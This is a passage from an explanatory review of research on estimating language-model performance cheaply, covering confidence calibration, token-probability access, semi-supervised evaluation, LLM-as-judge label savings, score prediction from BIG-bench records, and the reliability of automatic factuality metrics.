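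Another fix adjusts the confidence that a model states in words. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence clusters at a few high values after reinforcement learning. An extra round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning spread these values out. It cut calibration error from 22.71 to 10.97 points on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, when the model could write up to 10,000 tokens. It also made average confidence follow accuracy more closely across tasks, as accuracy estimation requires. Only people who can train the model can use this method.

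### Access to token probabilities

Users can no longer get the probabilities for many commercial models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities. In April 2026, *LLMbench* (2026) noted that Anthropic's public interface returned none for Claude, while Google and OpenAI still supplied them for their models.

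*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that by August, OpenAI was the only laboratory still returning probabilities for its newest models, and only with reasoning effort set to "none". The probabilities are therefore available only when the model answers immediately, which is not how most people would use it on a hard task. A meta-model would have to use the model's confidence without reasoning to predict its accuracy with reasoning.

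Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, because whoever runs them can compute every probability. For closed models, the obvious substitute is stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends it because it works with nearly all of them. Ren and colleagues also asked their models to state a confidence for each row. The average stated confidence was strongly related to performance for GPT-4o, but much less so for the three weaker models. Whether a profile of stated confidences would do better is an open question.

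### Agreement between models

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) used an older approach that needs only the models' answers. They fine-tuned many copies of a model on one task and counted how often pairs of copies gave the same answer, both on familiar data and on a changed version of it. On many datasets, the copies' accuracies on the two versions fall along a straight line (after a standard transformation), and their rates of agreement fall along nearly the same line. Researchers can therefore find the line from agreement, which requires no labels, and use it to convert each copy's known accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the changed data.

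The method only works if the copies make different mistakes. On one set of questions about Reddit posts, the estimates were off by 3.5% of the true score when the copies started with different random final layers, and by 9.6% when they differed only in the order of their training data. The method suits a changed version of a known task, and it requires several fine-tuned models, which Hu and colleagues consider impractical for large language models.

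### Adding a few labels

Someone who can label even twenty examples has better options. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, introduced semi-supervised model evaluation, which runs several classifiers on the same examples and uses all their scores together. It assumes that examples with the same correct answer tend to get similar sets of scores, and so form a cluster. The method alternates between guessing which cluster each unlabelled example belongs to and re-estimating the clusters from those guesses. The few labelled examples keep their true answers throughout. For an example with scores $\mathbf{s}$, the probability that the correct answer is $k$ is then:

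$$P(y=k \mid \mathbf{s}) = \frac{P(y=k)\,P(\mathbf{s}\mid y=k)}{\sum_j P(y=j)\,P(\mathbf{s}\mid y=j)}$$

The method draws answers from these probabilities, marks every classifier against them, and averages over many draws.

With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the method estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average across five two-way classification tasks, including hospital admissions and toxic comments. The next-best method was off by 3.4 points on average. The method's error was 5.6 times smaller than when accuracy was estimated from the 20 labelled examples alone, but only 1.6 times smaller with 100 labelled examples. For classifiers built from language models, the error was 2.3 times smaller, averaged over tasks and performance measures.

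The method needs the classifiers' probabilities, and the labelled and unlabelled examples must come from the same distribution. Its labels come from the new task, which is a big advantage over the 2023 meta-model. For example, if the tax law has changed, twenty newly labelled tax questions will probably show the change.

### How many labels an automatic judge can save

Another way to save labels is to have a language model mark the answers and use a few true labels to correct its bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many labels this can save. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers and passes 80% of them. On 50 other answers that people have also marked, the judge's pass rate is 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 74%.

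This estimate is right on average, but the correction is based on only 50 labels. Using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it marks. In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the reduction was smaller than this in most cases.

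The paper extends the result to judges that give probabilities. Suppose someone recalibrates a model's confidence so that a score of $r$ means a chance $r$ of being correct. If $r$ is at least 0.5 on every question, then $r^2 + (1-r)^2 \le r$. Averaged over the questions, this inequality is the condition the theorem requires, so a model's own confidence can also save at most half the labels under this kind of bias correction.

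The theorem's limit applies only to estimates that are right on average for the task in question. It doesn't apply to the 2023 meta-model, which has no labels from the new task to ensure that its estimates are right on average. Semi-supervised model evaluation doesn't guarantee this either. It relies on its assumption about clusters, and it can use several classifiers, which may be more accurate together than any one of them.

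The number of labels needed can fall further when the judge is better than the model it marks. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce it by up to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues expect such savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that corrected judge scores can give better estimates than human marking alone, most clearly when the judge is accurate and the evaluated model is right about half the time.

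*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models can be wrong if researchers measure a judge's bias once and apply the same correction to every new model. Reusing the correction saves labels, but the correction may not hold equally well for different models.

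## Jia's other studies of cheaper and more reliable evaluation

Jia writes on his website that he wants to understand modern language-processing systems and "ensure that they are reliable". In the abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation*, a May 2022 talk at the University of California, Irvine, he says that language-processing models score highly on benchmarks that resemble their training data but are unreliable on other data. He proposed building harder benchmarks that test models on the rarer kinds of example in a dataset.

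Those are Jia's own statements. He wrote his papers on evaluation with other researchers, so the recommendations in them are joint. Most of these papers examine a way to save money on evaluation, such as running fewer tests or replacing human markers, and how much one can save before the results become misleading.

### Predicting scores from past runs

Four of the five people who wrote the confidence-profile study also tried to predict a model's score on a task without running the model on it. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used published results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers. Each record gives the model's family and size, the task, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the score on a scale from 0 to 1.

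Filtering left 56,143 records, covering 51 models from six families, 313 subtasks, and prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 solved examples. These records make up about 70% of all possible combinations, so the task is mostly to fill gaps in a table.

The simplest of their predictors adds three numbers:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + b_m + b_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all records, $b_m$ is an adjustment for the model, and $b_t$ is an adjustment for the task with a given number of solved examples. If the average is 0.40, the model usually scores 0.10 above it, and scores on the task are usually 0.20 below it, the prediction is 0.30. Under this formula, a better model is better by the same amount on every task. Boosted trees and a small neural network can also learn that, for example, model size matters more for arithmetic than for other tasks.

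Ye and colleagues measured success mainly by $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average score $\bar{y}$. The last column of the table gives the neural network's root mean square error, which weights large errors more heavily than a plain average of the error sizes does.

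| Records held out for testing | $R^2$, simple sum | $R^2$, boosted trees | $R^2$, neural network | Network's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| All prompts for a model on a task | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 6.2 |
| All sizes and prompts for a family on a task | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 7.4 |
| A group of families on a group of tasks | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 8.4 |

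Random splits make prediction easy because they leave very similar records in the training data. Suppose the predictor has to estimate a model's score on a task with two solved examples in the prompt. The 80% of records it trains on probably include the same model's scores on that task with one example and with three. The average of those two scores would usually be close to the correct one.

The hardest split in the table removes these neighbours. The researchers divided the families and the tasks into three groups each, and held out one group of families on one group of tasks at a time. The predictor's $R^2$ of 0.86 is still high, but neither the families nor the tasks were new to it, because its training data included the held-out families' scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the held-out tasks.

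This predictor couldn't handle a completely new task. Each task is a separate yes-or-no input, and the network learns what that input means from past scores on the task. The method therefore needs other models' scores on the same task, so somebody must already have written the correct answers. The confidence profile doesn't need correct answers for the new task, but it needs the model's answers and their probabilities. Someone with a new, unlabelled task would therefore need the confidence profile, while the records are more useful to a developer who has a new model and a large labelled benchmark that is expensive to run.

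Such a developer often wants to predict the performance of a model larger than any before it, and the predictions were much worse for such models. When Ye and colleagues held out every record for Google's largest PaLM model, $R^2$ was 0.15 and the error was 27 points. For OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, the figures were 0.70 and 13 points. Adding a tenth of the held-out PaLM records to the training data raised $R^2$ to 0.68, so running a few tasks on the new model helps a lot.

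Some abilities, called emergent abilities, seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers often describe them as unpredictable. On the random split, the network predicted scores on tasks involving these abilities almost as well as on other tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 compared with 0.95. Its training data probably included the same jump in another model or with a different number of solved examples. With less information, it sometimes predicted jumps that didn't happen.

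A predictor can also have a high $R^2$ but compare models poorly, because $R^2$ pools all the tasks and rises when the predictor separates easy tasks from hard ones. Ye and colleagues therefore also calculated a rank correlation within each task to measure how well the network ordered the models and prompts. It averaged 0.61 on the random split and 0.42 on the hardest one. Ignoring ties, 0.42 means that about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

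### Choosing which tasks to run

If scores on some tasks predict scores on the rest, a developer can run a small part of the benchmark and estimate the remaining scores. Ye and colleagues looked for the set of tasks that best predicts the others. To test each candidate set, they treated one model family as new, gave the predictor that family's scores on the chosen tasks, and measured $R^2$ on the remaining tasks.

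They compared their sets with BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection with 24 subtasks in their data. The best of 5,000 random sets of eight subtasks was about as informative as BIG-bench Hard, at a third of the size. Even random sets of 16 could match it. BIG-bench Hard is therefore a poor guide to performance on the whole benchmark, though this isn't really a fault, since its makers chose the tasks for their difficulty.

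The choice of subtasks can change which model is predicted to do better. On the full benchmark, a GPT-3 model beat a two-billion-parameter Google model on 30% of tasks, lost on 14% and tied on the rest. Predictions from BIG-bench Hard put the Google model ahead, by 20% to 10%. Predictions from a different set of 24 subtasks correctly put GPT-3 ahead, but by 25% to 19%, much too small a gap.

Variety seems to make a set of tasks informative. The researchers grouped tasks that the neural network represented similarly and took the most central task from each group. The resulting sets matched or beat the best of 5,000 random sets, although the researchers did not use $R^2$ as a target when grouping the tasks.

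Jia and his coauthors recommend sets like these for testing new models, unless the tester has a more specific goal. They also say that developers often choose tasks arbitrarily, which makes models hard to compare. However, their evidence comes from only six families released between 2020 and 2022, and three of those are variants of one Google design. When one variant was treated as the new family, its close relatives could still be in the training data. A family without such relatives would probably be harder to predict.

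### Replacing human markers

Running fewer tasks saves computing time, but much of the cost of evaluating summaries and long answers is paying people to check them. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic metrics meant to do part of this checking. Each metric is a language model that judges whether a source document fully supports a claim. Two were OpenAI models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three were smaller open-weight models from the MiniCheck series.

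The researchers compared the metrics with human labels on 11 datasets, one of which they split into four, making 14. The usual score for such metrics is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the metric accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. GPT-4-turbo and the best MiniCheck model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, both averaged about 77%.

The two metrics often flagged different claims, though. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either metric flagged as unsupported were flagged by both. A developer looking for a system's typical mistakes would get a different list from each metric.

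Equal balanced accuracy can also go with very different estimates of how often a system makes things up. If $e$ is the true share of unsupported claims, $c$ the share of those that the metric catches, and $a$ the share of supported claims that it accepts, then:

$$\text{estimated error rate} = e\,c + (1-e)(1-a)$$

About 19.5% of the claims in TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries, were unsupported. GPT-4-turbo caught 41% of them and accepted 96% of the supported claims. MiniCheck-RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, caught 63% and accepted 75%. Both have a balanced accuracy of about 69%, but the formula gives an estimated error rate of 11% for GPT-4-turbo and 32% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa. These estimates are close to the averages in Godbole and Jia's results.

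The gap widens for whole summaries, because a single unsupported claim makes a summary count as wrong. For one system, people found errors in 49% of summaries. GPT-4-turbo's estimate was 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's was 79%.

A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the same metric can be too lenient on one dataset and too strict on another. GPT-3.5-turbo underestimated every system's error rate by 1 to 6 points on MediaSum, but overestimated it by 10 to 21 points on summaries of meetings from the same collection.

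Comparisons between systems were more robust, but not fully reliable. On the datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4-turbo's results disagreed with the human labels on whether two systems differed significantly in 26% of pairs, and Bespoke-MiniCheck's did in 20%. No metric ever gave a significantly higher score to the system that people had found significantly worse.

### Paraphrases and long documents

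All five metrics relied heavily on shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured the share of each claim's adjacent word pairs that also appeared in the document. The metrics tended to reject supported claims that were worded differently from the document and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of its wording. For summaries and long answers, they detected only about half of the unsupported claims that copied the most. A system that rephrases its sources well may therefore get a worse score than one that copies them and changes a crucial detail.

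Metrics that can't process a long document at once split it into pieces and accept a claim only if a single piece supports it, so they may reject a claim that combines facts from distant pages. To measure this effect, the researchers limited Bespoke-MiniCheck to pieces of 500 tokens. On a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, the share of supported claims it wrongly rejected rose from 16% to 36%.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, also found that every metric they tested did much worse on cases where surface features don't reveal the answer. Most metrics gave summaries higher scores when the researchers added harmless sentences with no content.

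### Correcting the metrics with a few labels

Godbole and Jia tried three ways to correct Bespoke-MiniCheck's estimates. In each, they used human labels for one system's output and then tested the correction on five other systems. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true error rates.

| Source material | No correction | Solving the formula for $e$ | Cut-off tuned to match the error rate | Cut-off tuned for balanced accuracy |
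|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 15.3 | **1.9** | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | **2.3** | 10.2 |
| Web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | **3.4** | 20.2 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | **6.0** | 19.3 |

The best method adjusts the cut-off score for accepting a claim until the metric's estimated error rate matches the one from human judgments. Tuning the cut-off for balanced accuracy, which the leaderboard uses to rank metrics, made the estimates worse every time.

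The more principled-looking approach, solving the formula for $e$, requires dividing by $c + a - 1$, so small mistakes in the two rates can become large ones in the result. It also requires enough unsupported claims to measure $c$. When the researchers used labels from the system with the fewest errors, the average gap on CNN and Daily Mail news reached 65.6 points.

Godbole and Jia advise checking a metric against human judgments in each new domain before relying on it. They also say that researchers shouldn't claim one system hallucinates less than another based on a metric alone, and should check the metric's judgments on both systems' output. They acknowledge that the human labels may themselves contain mistakes. They tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well judge better, though that would also need checking against human judgments.

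### Earlier work on confidence and noise

Three years before the confidence-profile paper, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied misleading confidence in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mix of such questions and questions from other datasets. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on the familiar kind of question and 45% on the others. They then trained a small second model to predict which answers were wrong, using examples from a different unfamiliar dataset. With the second model, the system could answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, up from 48% using confidence alone. This suggests that labels from one unfamiliar dataset can help correct confidence on another, an assumption the meta-model also relies on. The method worked best when the two unfamiliar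 datasets were similar.

Even a test with correct answers can be too small to be useful. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson, Jia and three colleagues (2020) studied statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real difference. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The average improvement that papers claimed on MRPC was 0.63 points. MRPC has 1,725 questions, while the meta-model's estimates were typically about as accurate as those from 32 labelled examples, so neither the meta-model nor a sample of that size could tell two similarly accurate models apart. They suggest retiring tests like MRPC or making them larger.

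*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) found that some automatic metrics pick the better of two translation systems more reliably than people do when human judgments are few or the systems are nearly equal. Human scores are right on average but vary from sample to sample, while a metric's scores are biased but vary less. The same trade-off explains how a meta-model with no labels from a new task can estimate accuracy as well as a small labelled sample does. Across 1,324 pairs of systems, people picked the wrong one about 5% of the time with all the available judgments, usually well over a thousand per system. The metric BERTScore was wrong about 9% of the time after an adjustment for noise. Metrics were much less accurate for summaries, where even the best picked the wrong system about 30% of the time.

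A small sample can also go further if its questions are well chosen. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates each model's skill and each question's difficulty together. In the usual two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\theta-\beta)}}$$

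Here $\theta$ is the model's skill, $\beta$ is the question's difficulty, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, gives almost no information about which model is better. Jia and his co-authors report that the method can help choose which questions to label and find wrong labels. According to *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), later researchers used the same approach to reproduce full-benchmark rankings with as few as 100 questions.

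Jia's ALLeGRo Lab also worked on Hubble (ICLR 2026), a suite of models for studying memorisation. Researchers can use it to run controlled experiments on test-set contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training.
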